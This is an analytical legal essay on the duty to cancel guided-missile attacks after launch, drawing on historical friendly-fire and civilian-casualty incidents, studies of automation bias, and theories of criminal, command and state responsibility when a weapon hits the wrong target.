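When the crew has no link to the weapon after launch, the crew's best defence is that it looked carefully before firing, along the road as well as at the junction. The commander's inability to cancel the attack doesn't excuse a poor judgement at launch. Schmitt and Thurnher make the related point that the longer an autonomous weapon operates after the last human input, the less reasonable the decision to use it generally becomes.

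The crew with a working link is in a worse legal position if nobody watches. If the drone leaves for another task at launch, the bus does not become apparent to anyone, so on a literal reading nobody breaches the duty to cancel. But the crew had the equipment to see the bus and turn the missile away, and five seconds would have been enough. The duty of constant care and the duty to choose "methods" as well as "means" both favour keeping the drone overhead unless a more urgent task needs it. If the drone stays and its operator sees the bus but cannot contact the crew, the fault lies with whoever arranged the communications.

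If jamming cuts the link without warning, nobody has the practical possibility of cancelling that the British statement requires. If the crew knew that the enemy was jamming the area, it should have treated launch as the last chance to decide, as Schmitt and Thurnher advise commanders who send autonomous weapons into such places. That might mean waiting for a gap between buses or choosing a weapon with a shorter flight. It can also be argued that the attacker must protect the link. CCDCOE suggests that feasible precautions could include securing a missile's control system against hackers who might redirect it, but concedes that no state has explicitly accepted such a duty. This suggestion concerns hacking, so applying it to jamming would extend it.

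In the last version the commander has two missiles on the launcher and fires the one without a link. This could be reasonable for any of three reasons, because feasibility takes military considerations into account. The enemy might locate a radio transmitter and shell the crew, the linked missile might be the only one able to reach a more dangerous target later that day, or the linked missile might have a larger warhead. If both missiles were equally effective and he just took the nearer one, Schmitt and Thurnher's comparison would count against him. Whether he would also be guilty of a crime depends on his state of mind.

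### What would settle the dispute

A treaty could settle the question, but the Geneva drafts have not done so. The version of 5 June 2026, which Sari examined, required human judgement and control without implying constant direct control, and called for "assessment of legal obligations by a human". He points out that this could mean that a person must make every legal assessment, or only that a person must be accountable for it. An instrument confined to autonomous weapons would also exclude missiles whose users had chosen the target themselves. To settle the question for those missiles, a treaty would have to specify whether users must be able to stop each one in flight, and whether feasibility depends on the equipment a crew has or on what its government could have bought.

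State practice might also settle the question, though more slowly. Melzer and Boothby explain that customary law requires both a common practice and a belief among states that the law requires it. Diverted missiles are poor evidence of that belief. Schmitt and King note that crews also divert weapons to protect their own troops, or to stay below a limit on civilian casualties that is stricter than the law, and that the detailed instructions are usually classified. Military manuals would be better evidence because they are often public and state a legal opinion. If several governments wrote in their manuals that commanders must prefer a recallable weapon when one is available and no less effective, the choice-of-weapon reading would gain support even without consensus in Geneva.

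A court could also decide, although the cases Sari cites on verification concern a different point. In *Strugar*, for example, a war crimes tribunal looked for credible intelligence that there were military targets in the Old Town of Dubrovnik when forces shelled it. A judge applying Article 57(2)(b) would need to know what each person saw and could still have done in the last seconds of the weapon's flight. The attacking state would hold most recordings of those seconds. A claim by one state against another might test the choice of weapon more easily, since the court could ask what else the attacker had in stock. Even then, the claimant would probably have to show actual harm. CCDCOE finds hints in legal writing and state practice that a failure to take precautions is not a violation if no harm results.

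## Whether people cancel attacks in time when they can

Accident inquiries sometimes reconstruct, almost second by second, what people saw before a weapon struck and what they could still have done. The useful facts about each accident below are whether anyone could have cancelled the attack, whether they tried, and whether cancelling would have changed the result.

### Two ships and no way to recall the missile

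On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, Argentine aircraft fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at a group of British ships and turned for home. Both hit the Atlantic Conveyor, a merchant ship carrying helicopters and stores. According to *Atlantic Conveyor*, an amateur history site, twelve of the crew died and ten of the ship's twelve helicopters were lost. The British hoped to decoy Exocets with chaff, clouds of metal strips that return a large radar echo. The usual explanation, for which the evidence is indirect, is that chaff drew these two missiles away from the warships and their seekers then found the merchant ship.

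The pilots had no link to the missiles, and a link would not have saved the ship, because they had fired at distant radar echoes and could not see what the missiles were approaching. They would probably also have been glad to hit a ship bringing helicopters to the war. Only the British had a reason to stop the missiles. The Week's *France and the Falklands War missile* (2022) reported that British MPs wanted an inquiry into claims, denied by President Mitterrand, that the French-made Exocets contained technology to disarm them. If such technology had existed, it would have let the French government cancel attacks, and buyers would have good reason to refuse a missile that had it.

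In December 1988, an American F/A-18 fired a Harpoon anti-ship missile at a target ship during an exercise off Hawaii. The missile carried no explosive, but it hit the Indian freighter Jagvivek near the radio room and killed a crewman. The Los Angeles Times' *Freighter in Restricted Waters When Hit by Missile, Navy Says* (1988) quotes the Navy's explanation that the pilot fired close enough to the freighter's path "for the missile to guide on it instead of the original target". The Navy said the freighter was in restricted waters. Its captain said the missile range had given him a course to steer and had told him he was clear of the danger area 40 minutes before the impact.

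The pilot fired from beyond visual range of both ships. At the speed and range the Navy gave, 684 miles an hour and 65 miles, a Harpoon can fly for nearly six minutes, and a freighter at 15 knots covers more than 2.5 kilometres in that time. With a link to the missile, somebody might have had time to turn it away, but only if they were watching the freighter. A Navy spokesman did not know whether the pilot had seen the impact. Better surveillance before launch would have prevented the accident without a link.

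### The train on the Grdelica bridge

On 12 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft attacked a railway bridge over the Grdelica gorge in Serbia with bombs that its crew guided by video. A five-carriage passenger train moved onto the bridge while the first bomb was in the air. The bomb cut one carriage in half, and a second bomb also hit the train. The attack killed at least 10 people and injured at least 15.

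A committee that reviewed NATO's campaign for the prosecutor of the UN's Yugoslavia tribunal considered two accounts of how much time the crew had. General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, said the pilot saw a flash of movement with less than a second to go and could no longer "dump" the bomb. Ekkehard Wenz, who analysed the cockpit video, argued that the crew had considerably longer. The committee thought that even on his estimate they probably had less than 7 or 8 seconds. Amnesty International's *“Collateral Damage” or Unlawful Killings?* cites a German newspaper's report that NATO had shown the video at three times its real speed, which made the train seem to race onto the bridge. A NATO spokesman told Amnesty that analysts sped up tapes because they had so many to view.

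By Clark's account, nobody could have saved the train from the first bomb, though by Wenz's a very alert crew might have. The calculation of the last cancel point allowed five seconds to notice a bus, decide and turn a missile away, and the same allowance would leave two or three seconds to spare here. But the committee found that the crosshairs stayed on the bridge throughout, and Clark described a pilot staring at his aim point on a screen about 5 inches across. Steering a bomb accurately requires that concentration, which makes it hard to watch for anything else.

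A second observer with a wider view would have had a better chance. At a plausible speed of 80 kilometres an hour, the train would have been nearly 700 metres from the bridge half a minute before impact, though the walls of the gorge might have hidden it.

A lack of time does not explain the second bomb. The pilot knew that he had hit a train and that the bridge was still standing, and Clark said that he "believed he still had to accomplish his mission". He flew round again and aimed at the opposite end of the bridge from where the train had come. Wenz estimated that the bridge was 50 metres long, about the length of two railway carriages, so the new aim point was not far from the wreck. By the time the bomb was close, smoke and cloud covered the bridge, and the train had slid forward to where the bomb struck.

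The committee decided that the first bomb did not provide a sufficient basis for an investigation. Its members disagreed about whether the use of the second involved an element of recklessness, and its report does not give their reasons, but they agreed that the prosecutor should not investigate the incident. This decision concerned criminal prosecution, and a crew can breach the duty to cancel an attack without committing a crime. The crew could have kept the second bomb on the aircraft or, if the link was working, steered it into the hillside once smoke hid the bridge.

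### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who led the US Army's efforts to improve Patriot operators' vigilance after the shootdowns, describes both cases in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Hawley explains that an operator must authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. In either mode, an operator can abort a missile in flight.

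The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radar missile and showed it heading straight for the battery. The classification criteria were broad because they covered every anti-radar missile in the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The Tornado's identification equipment probably had a power fault that its crew could not see. The battery's crew also lacked one set of identification codes, and their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

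The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The British board of inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Holding fire a little longer would therefore probably have saved the two airmen, without any need to stop a missile in flight. But the Army had trained the crew to engage early and trust the system. The summary of the inquiry does not cover whether they could have aborted the missile after launch.

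After the Tornado shootdown, commanders tried to add a check before firing. Batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone made them ready. Electromagnetic interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only that the batteries should prepare. Because they were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile flew to where the ballistic missile should have been, switched on its seeker, and found a US Navy F/A-18. This is the search-area problem described in the section on seekers, except that here the intended target never existed.

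An Army board later recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, saying he had enough evidence to end the engagement after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. He doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft, and says they followed their training. Hawley's view is more convincing, because the director had not meant to fire, and anyone who believed the false track was real would have seen a reason to let the missile continue.

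The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, explains that trusting the Patriot system was unwise because coalition flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. Patriot crews engaged nine real ballistic missiles during a month in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the system had mistaken only one sortie in 4,500 for a missile, false alarms would have been as common as real ones. The board called for more operator involvement and for changes in software, displays and training.

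An Army briefing also found that Patriot operators had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied", according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

### Two American cruisers

The US Navy had made a similar mistake with far worse results on 3 July 1988, when the cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 while fighting Iranian gunboats, killing all 290 people on board. Cox (2018) explains in *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history, that the rules of engagement allowed a captain to fire if he perceived hostile intent towards his ship. The crew mistook the airliner for a fighter and believed it was descending towards them, although the ship's computer recorded that it was climbing.

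The Navy's investigation found that the captain had about 3 minutes 40 seconds between first regarding the aircraft as a possible threat and deciding to fire. The missiles then took around 20 seconds to arrive. They needed the ship's radar to light up the target, so the crew could in principle have made them miss by cutting the beam. The crew had no reason to do so because nobody in command had corrected the mistake despite several minutes of accurate data, and another 20 seconds would have helped little.

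In December 2024, the cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American aircraft in the Red Sea after the ship's crew mistook returning F/A-18s for Houthi anti-ship missiles. The Navy's investigation is unusually informative because the people who recognised the mistake were in the aircraft. The first jet's crew saw the missile launch and thought it was meant for a drone, then ejected when it turned towards them. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), someone then called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The ship fired two missiles within about a minute. The battle watch captain gave no order to break off, hold fire or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report.

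In American air-defence terminology, "cease fire" lets missiles already in flight continue, while "hold fire" requires the crew to stop them from intercepting if technically possible. An immediate hold-fire order would probably have come too late for the first jet that USS Gettysburg fired on, but it might have stopped the second shot. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that some calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored. The U.S. Navy partly blamed a "lack of forceful backup" aboard the cruiser, which suggests that nobody on board challenged the decision to fire firmly enough.

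The second missile missed, passing one or two plane-lengths behind its target after the crew lit their afterburners and saw the missile's motor burn out. Fox News reported at the time that the Navy was examining whether the Gettysburg had switched off the missile's guidance. If it had, this would be a rare public example of a crew cancelling an air-defence shot in flight, but neither Air Force Times nor The War Zone attributes the miss to the ship.

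| Attack | Could anyone cancel after launch? | Did anyone? | Would it have changed the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic Conveyor, 1982 | No | | No, because the pilots wanted to hit a ship |
| Jagvivek, 1988 | Apparently not | | Only if someone was watching the freighter |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | In principle, for about 20 seconds | No | Yes |
| Grdelica, first bomb, 1999 | Until the last seconds | No | Not on NATO's account, possibly on Wenz's |
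| Grdelica, second bomb, 1999 | Probably, as with the first bomb | No | Probably |
| Tornado, 2003 | Yes, according to Hawley | No | Yes, if in time, though waiting to fire would probably have been enough |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Yes | No | Yes, if in time |
| Gettysburg, first missile, 2024 | Probably | No | Probably too late once the warning came |
| Gettysburg, second missile, 2024 | Probably | Unclear | The missile missed |

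In the four air-defence shootdowns, the people who fired believed the target was an enemy. A cancel option is useful only to someone who has begun to doubt the target, and their doubt came too late or not at all. The second bomb at Grdelica was different because the pilot knew about the train and carried on.

### Attacks that people called off

This list can show how cancelling fails, but nobody can use it to calculate how often. Suppose crews had 1,000 chances to cancel a mistaken attack and took 990 of them. The public would hear about the ten accidents and very few of the 990 successes. If crews had only ten chances and took none, the public record would look much the same. Accidents leave wreckage, grieving families and an official inquiry, whereas a missile that comes down in an empty field leaves a cockpit recording that is usually classified.

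American crews divert weapons often enough to have a name for it, "shift cold" (discussed in the section on the duty to cancel). The Israeli military has released videos in which missiles veer away from their targets after civilians appear. The videos show that diversion works, but the military chooses which ones to publish, so viewers can't tell how many similar strikes went ahead.

The tribunal committee documented an attack that NATO halted between bomb drops. On 14 April 1999, NATO pilots attacked vehicles near Djakovica in Kosovo that they took for a military convoy. Many of the vehicles were carrying refugees, and the attacks killed about 70 to 75 people. The first bomb fell at about 11.10. At about 12.40 someone questioned the target, because Serbian forces did not usually travel in convoys of that size. At around 13.00 NATO suspended the attacks until pilots could verify the target.

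The committee gave NATO credit for stopping as soon as it suspected the presence of civilians, but by the committee's own timeline around 20 minutes passed between the doubt and the order to stop. One aircraft dropped three more bombs between 12.35 and 12.45, though it is unclear whether any of them fell after the doubt arose. NATO also said that the vehicles looked like tractors on the cockpit video but like military vehicles to the naked eye from about 5 kilometres up. The pilots relied on the naked eye and attacked, even though they had better evidence on board in the video.

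The crew of a single aircraft or battery can also decide not to fire. The Gettysburg's crew had targeted a third F/A-18 but did not shoot at it. Such decisions are probably the most common kind of cancelled attack and among the least likely to be reported.

### What experiments on supervisors have found

Experimenters can count successes as well as failures, because they decide when the automation goes wrong. Their results are most relevant to people who supervise a system that fires by itself, like the Patriot crews.

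One difficulty is staying attentive. During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked men to watch a pointer that moved in regular steps and to report occasional double-length jumps. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. A Patriot crew may wait much longer for a real alarm. After the 2003 shootdowns, an American general asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

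People who are busy with other tasks miss more of an automated system's failures when its reliability is constant than when it varies. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had 24 volunteers do two manual flight-simulation tasks while an automated system watched the engines. The volunteers noticed 82% of the system's failures when its reliability varied, but only about 33% when it stayed constant. Volunteers who only had to monitor the engines noticed nearly all the failures, so the misses came from dividing attention between tasks.

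People may also follow a machine's advice against other evidence, which psychologists call automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, tested 80 students on a simulated flight task. On events that the automated aid did not flag, students who had the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it. The earlier experiment on Tomahawk software found a similar effect among operators who only had to approve a recommendation.

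Newer studies have tested advice from AI. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook and colleagues (2024) showed more than 500 people brief images and asked them to tell enemies from civilians in a simulated drone mission. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, most participants changed their answers, and accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 44 doctors to receive either correct advice from a language model or advice that included deliberate errors. Although all 44 had taken a course on using AI, those who received the errors scored about 73% on diagnostic cases, compared with 85% for the others.

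Reaction time has been studied most in cars. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang et al., 2019) combined 129 studies of drivers who had to take back control from an automated system. They took about 2.7 seconds on average, though times varied widely. The earlier calculation allowed two seconds for an operator to recognise a bus and decide to cancel, which is somewhat optimistic for someone who has been relying on automation. Unlike a driver who needs to brake, an operator may also have to get a commander's permission, which would take longer.

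Most of these volunteers were not soldiers, and nobody could die in the experiments. Trained crews have more at stake, which might make them more careful, but they also face more stress and fatigue. The closest evidence about real crews comes from Hawley, who writes that mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in later operational tests of Patriot software, particularly when operators faced situations they had not trained for. This is an expert's observation, and he gives no counts.

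An operator who steers a weapon onto its target has a different problem. The pilot over Grdelica was certainly paying attention, but only to the aim point.

### Heller's argument and the replies

In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law and an adviser on war crimes to the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, uses evidence of human weakness against the case for human control. He argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare machines with an ideal soldier who perceives accurately, reasons calmly and carries out what he decides. Psychological research shows that no such soldier exists, especially in combat, where bias, fear, anger and physical limits distort decisions. Heller expects that, as sensors and AI improve, autonomous weapons will comply with the law of war better than people do.

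He also denies that a machine decides to kill. In his view, it applies targeting rules that people programmed, so the decision belongs to whoever determined what it would attack. He would replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human certification", which shifts the emphasis from controlling weapons to certifying them.

The record partly supports this, since no one clearly saved the aircraft or train in any of these accidents by cancelling a shot in flight. Hawley, who has worked with Patriot for decades, largely agrees about supervision. He calls reliable supervisory control of a complex system an unreasonable expectation, and says that officials claim "positive human control" when there is little more than "a warm body" at the console.

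But he draws a different conclusion from Heller. He accepts automatic operation when many ballistic missiles arrive at once, because people cannot keep up. In other situations he wants crews who know the system can be wrong and who train on hard cases until they can tell when to distrust it. The British inquiry suggests this could work, since a crew trained to recognise false alarms might have held fire long enough for the computer to reclassify the Tornado.

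Defenders of human control can also reply that a fallible supervisor may still be better than none. Suppose a seeker picks the wrong vehicle in 2% of attacks. A supervisor who catches a third of those errors in time reduces the rate to about 1.3%, and one who catches 82% reduces it to about 0.4%. An unnecessary cancellation usually wastes a missile, but the harm is much greater in air defence, where an incoming missile that the supervisor wrongly spares may kill the crew.

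A cancel option can lead to more strikes on the wrong vehicle, even if supervisors catch some errors, when it makes people less careful before launch. Suppose a careful launch with no link would hit the wrong vehicle in 2% of attacks. If a commander relies on the link and fires into heavier traffic, where the seeker would pick the wrong vehicle in 6% of attacks, a supervisor who catches a third of those errors still leaves a rate of 4%, twice that of the careful launch. American doctrine avoids this problem by telling planners not to count on aborting a weapon after launch.

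Heller's prediction about future machines is also of little use for judging current seekers, which cannot recognise a surrender or an ambulance. Machines may eventually do better than people at a narrow task, such as telling a tank from a bus, well before they do better at judging whether civilian deaths would be excessive.

His alternative, certification, also depends on fallible people. People wrote the criteria that classified the Tornado as a missile, and they did so without the pressure of an approaching radar track. Certification gives people more time and better conditions for judgement than a Patriot crew has. But one person's mistake can be repeated in every battery that uses the same software, and the crew are the last people able to notice it.

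## Who is responsible when a weapon that cannot be recalled hits the wrong target

Suppose the missile in the running example homes on the bus instead of the personnel carrier and kills all 30 passengers. The missile has no link, so nobody could have turned it away. Several people contributed to the deaths. The commander ordered the launch, a soldier carried out the order, officials bought a missile without a link, lawyers approved it, and engineers decided what its seeker would accept as a match. Perhaps none of them committed a crime.

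*Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes the rules that apply. The law on war crimes holds individuals responsible for certain serious violations, while the law on state responsibility covers any breach of a state's obligations. Both an individual and a state can be responsible for the same attack. The study is about autonomous weapons, but the main legal tests are the same for a homing missile.

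The commander's responsibility depends largely on what risk he knew he was taking. In the earlier calculations, a bus was inside the search area one-eighth of the time, and the seeker accepted a bus as a match one time in five. If he fired without checking the road, the chance of hitting a bus was therefore at most one in 40, since the seeker might have locked on to the carrier instead.

### The commander's state of mind

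The *Rome Statute*, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, generally requires "intent and knowledge" for a conviction. Under Article 30, a person intends a consequence if he means to cause it or "is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events". The war crimes in Article 8 include "intentionally directing attacks against the civilian population as such" or against individual civilians. A commander would meet this test if he wanted to kill the passengers or knew that the seeker was practically certain to home on the bus. The Court would probably acquit a commander who took a one-in-40 risk, because he knew only that the deaths might occur.

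Article 8 also covers disproportionate attacks, but only if the attacker knows that the civilian harm will be "clearly excessive" compared with the overall military advantage. A commander who expects to hit a carrier on a road that looks empty does not have this knowledge.

Article 85 of Additional Protocol I has a lower threshold. It makes it a war crime to attack civilians "wilfully" and cause death or serious injury. Bo and colleagues report that the ICRC's 1987 commentary takes "wilfully" to include recklessness, which means accepting that a result may happen without being certain of it, but not ordinary negligence, in which the person never has the result in mind. International criminal tribunals have adopted the same reading.

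| What the commander had in mind | "Wilfully" (Additional Protocol I) | "Intent and knowledge" (*Rome Statute*) |
|---|---|---|
| He wanted to hit the bus | Yes | Yes |
| He was practically certain that the missile would hit a bus | Yes | Yes |
| He knew of the risk and took it without good reason | Yes, according to the ICRC and the tribunals | Probably not |
| He should have thought of the risk but did not | No | No |
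| He could not have known of it | No | No |

A one-in-40 chance of killing 30 people is an expected toll of 0.75 lives. The commander could have removed most of that risk by searching the road or waiting for a bus to pass, so the risk is harder to justify, even if the expected toll might seem acceptable for destroying a personnel carrier.

Even if he was reckless, he aimed at the carrier, and a prosecutor would have to show that he nonetheless made civilians the object of his attack. Article 85's separate provision on indiscriminate attacks requires knowledge that the harm will be excessive, so recklessness is not enough. But judges and scholars count an attack as indiscriminate if the attacker failed to seek precise information about the target, and that failure can also be evidence that he meant to hit civilians. One careless launch at a real military vehicle would be weak evidence of that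 intent, while a series of launches at a busy road would be much stronger evidence.

Lawyers still dispute whether recklessness is enough for a war crime in customary law. *Recklessness Intent and War Crimes* (2021) points out that the claim that it is enough relies mainly on the rulings of international tribunals. States have the primary responsibility for trying offences committed in armed conflict, so what national courts and military codes require also matters. The tribunal committee that examined the Grdelica bridge attack could not agree on whether the second bomb involved recklessness, even though its members knew far more about that attack than most courts learn about the attacks they judge.

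Many scholars conclude that Article 30 excludes recklessness. Some argue that the Court could still convict a person who foresaw a high probability of killing civilians and accepted it, a state of mind that lawyers in continental Europe call *dolus eventualis*. One in 40 is not a high probability, so this argument would not help the prosecutor here.

Bo and colleagues note that some states punish certain war crimes committed through negligence, while others treat negligence in attack as a disciplinary or administrative matter. A commander who never considered that the weapon might hit a bus is more likely to face a disciplinary hearing than a war crimes trial.

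### A working link that nobody used

Now suppose the missile had a link. The drone operator reports the bus with 40 seconds left, and the commander decides to let the missile continue. He knows that a particular bus is about to enter the search area, and there is a one in five chance that the seeker will accept it. This is a much stronger case of recklessness than taking a general risk that some bus might be on the road. If the missile's camera then shows him that the seeker has locked on to the bus and he still does nothing, he knows that the deaths will follow, and his state of mind appears to meet even the Rome Statute's test.

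The remaining difficulty is that he had no guilty knowledge until after the launch, and then he did nothing. Article 86 of Additional Protocol I requires states to repress grave breaches that result from a failure to act when there is a duty to act, and the duty to cancel an attack is such a duty. But the delegates who drafted the Rome Statute could not agree on a general rule about omissions and left it out. Bo and colleagues consider it unsettled whether failing to abort an unlawful attack is a war crime.

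A prosecutor could argue that an attack lasts until impact, so a commander who holds the controls is still directing it. The argument is strongest for a laser-guided bomb, because someone must keep the laser spot on the target, which is an act. It is weaker for a missile that needs no further input after launch.

If nobody was watching when the bus appeared, the link does little to make anyone guilty of a war crime, because the crew did not know about the bus and were at most negligent. The link may still help investigators, because systems that exchange data with their operators can keep a log of what people saw and when. A missile without a link loses most of its record on impact.

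### The soldier who fired and the officers above

The soldier who pressed the button acted on the commander's judgement. Bo and colleagues argue that people who use a weapon may assume that those who made the earlier decisions acted in good faith, since no one person can check everything. The soldier's position would be different if he knew something the commander did not, for example if he heard the drone operator report the bus before he fired.

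Command responsibility looks more promising, because a commander can be convicted for carelessness, without intent. Under Article 28 of the *Rome Statute*, a military commander is criminally responsible for crimes by forces under his effective command if he knew or "should have known" about them, failed to control those forces properly, and failed to take the necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crimes or have them investigated.

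However, the rule makes a commander answer for other people's crimes, so if the soldier and the rest of the crew committed none, their superiors have no crime to answer for. Some writers have suggested treating an autonomous weapon as a subordinate, so that its commander would be responsible for what it does. Bo and colleagues set out the objection that a crime requires a guilty mind, which a weapon doesn't have. Governments in Geneva have also agreed that people cannot transfer accountability to machines.

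The legal scholars Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias argue that a commander can have effective control over an autonomous weapon if he monitors it constantly and can correct it or abort its mission. On that test, a missile with no link to its operator would be outside his control as soon as it left the launcher. An army could then protect its officers from prosecution by buying missiles that it cannot recall, which is a good reason not to use the test to judge a commander's guilt.

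Command responsibility works best when the crimes form a pattern. Suppose a missile battery deliberately fires at civilian traffic several times in a month, and the brigade commander reads the reports and does nothing. The crew's crimes are then the basis for his criminal responsibility. The Case Matrix Network notes in its guidelines on command responsibility that the Rome Statute adds a requirement of causation, so prosecutors must connect the later crimes to his failure to control the battery.

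### The people who bought, approved and designed the missile

The officials who chose a missile without a data link made the decision that mattered most for the passengers, because it meant the crew could not cancel the attack after launch. These officials are also among the people least likely to be held criminally responsible, because a failure to take precautions is not in itself a war crime and they did not carry out the attack.

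Officials and engineers involved in developing the weapon might be accomplices. Article 25 of the Rome Statute covers people who help to commit a crime, including by providing the means, but only if they do so "for the purpose of facilitating" it. An official who wanted a cheaper missile did not have that purpose, and neither did the engineer who set the threshold for a match. A war crime must also be connected to an armed conflict, and the engineer's work may have ended years before the war began. Bo and colleagues think the connection is easier to show if developers update a weapon's software during the fighting.

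Finding the responsible engineer would also be difficult. One team may have built the sensor, another collected the training pictures, and a third written the software that compares them, perhaps for a different product. The crew may then have changed the settings.

The hardest case is when a manufacturer knows that its seeker accepts a bus as a target one time in five and hides the test results. The commander believes the missile ignores buses, so he is not reckless and perhaps not negligent. The manufacturer wanted to win a contract, not to kill civilians, so it lacks the purpose required of an accomplice. If the missile then kills thirty people on a bus, it is possible that nobody is guilty of a war crime, even though the deception caused the deaths. National laws on fraud or defective products might apply, but they were not written for deaths in enemy territory.

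A legal review can reduce this problem by making the risk known to the commander. If the review approves the missile only for places without civilian traffic, and the manual repeats that limit, a commander who ignores it can hardly claim that he didn't know the risk. Bo and colleagues suggest that prosecutors could use the fact that he ignored the manual as evidence of intent or knowledge.

### The state

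A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the general rules in 2001, and most lawyers accept them as customary law. A state is responsible when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. It must then stop the conduct and make full reparation for the harm.

The missile crew are part of the armed forces, so their conduct counts as the state's own, even if they disobey instructions. A private manufacturer's conduct counts as the state's only if the state directed or controlled it or later adopted it as its own. But a state that is party to Additional Protocol I is still responsible for its own failure if it bought the missile without the review the protocol requires.

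Showing a breach is harder, because the rules on attacks contain conditions of their own. Some scholars think the ban on making civilians the object of attack covers only deliberate attacks. The proportionality rule depends on the harm the attacker expected. The duty to take precautions is the most likely basis for a claim, since a state can breach it through carelessness. Many lawyers would ask what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available. If the drone could easily have searched the road and nobody told its operator to search it, the state may well have breached the duty even though no one committed a crime.

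A state can also fail when no single person has. Suppose a test engineer knew that the seeker accepted buses as targets, a local intelligence officer knew the bus timetable, and neither had any reason to call the other. Each did an adequate job. The state employed both of them and could have set up a procedure to bring the two facts together. Bo and colleagues describe state responsibility as collective because many people carry out a state's obligations.

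Governments disagree about whether a state is responsible when every precaution was in place and the seeker still matched the wrong target. The United States holds that unintended harm to civilians from an accident or malfunction "is not a violation of IHL as such". Switzerland holds that states remain responsible for unlawful acts and the resulting harm, "including due to malfunction or other undesired or unexpected outcomes". The two positions are closer than they sound, because the Swiss one still refers to unlawful acts. It remains open whether a wrong match is unlawful when nobody was careless. On the American view it is not, and the state would owe the passengers' families nothing under these rules.

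The claim against the state is stronger if the crew had a link to the missile and didn't use it. The drone operator's knowledge and the crew's ability to redirect the missile are both attributed to the state. If the warning never reached the crew because the two units used different radio channels, each unit can blame the other, but the state can't avoid responsibility by blaming either one.

Some lawyers would prefer a rule that doesn't require proof of carelessness or a guilty mind. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) mention Rebecca Crootof's proposal for "war torts", modelled on the law that makes people pay for injuries they cause. States would be responsible for serious harm by autonomous weapons even when nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. This would suit the bus case well if it covered homing missiles, but states would have to agree to pay for accidents they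 now regard as lawful, and they have shown little interest in doing so.

### Sparrow and the responsibility gap

People may deserve moral blame even if no court can convict them. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in "Killer Robots" (2007) that some future weapons would leave nobody morally to blame either. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Sparrow started from the principle that a war can be just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it, then asked who that would be when a weapon with artificial intelligence makes its own choices and learns from experience.

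Programmers cannot predict what a weapon will do after it has learned for a while, and they may have warned the army that it would sometimes attack the wrong target. The commander sends it into action but does not control its choices, so blaming him becomes less fair as the weapon becomes more independent. Blaming the machine is pointless because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer. Sparrow therefore concluded that it would be wrong to use such weapons.

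Wars have always included deaths for which nobody was to blame, such as those from a shell that a gust carries off course, so a strict version of Sparrow's principle would rule out artillery. Sparrow answers that an officer who fires an ordinary weapon accepts the risk that it will go astray, and can fairly be held responsible for taking that risk. His objection applies to weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict well enough for an officer to be fairly held responsible.

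The missile in the running example is not one of them, because its seeker does not learn during the flight and applies a threshold that engineers chose. If they have tested the seeker on buses, the commander can know roughly how often it will make a mistake. If nobody has, neither the engineers nor the commander knows the risk, and the result looks very much like Sparrow's gap. But whoever decided to put the untested seeker into service can answer for that decision.

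### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, two philosophers of technology, offered a way to avoid such gaps in 2018. They hold that people have meaningful control over a system if it satisfies two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** its effects trace back to at least one person, among those who designed or used it, who understood what it could do and understood that others could fairly hold them to account for it.

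*Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) draws on the idea of "guidance control" from the philosophy of free will. People have guidance control over an action if they can reason about it beforehand, can change their minds for ethical reasons, and decide by their own reasoning without being manipulated.

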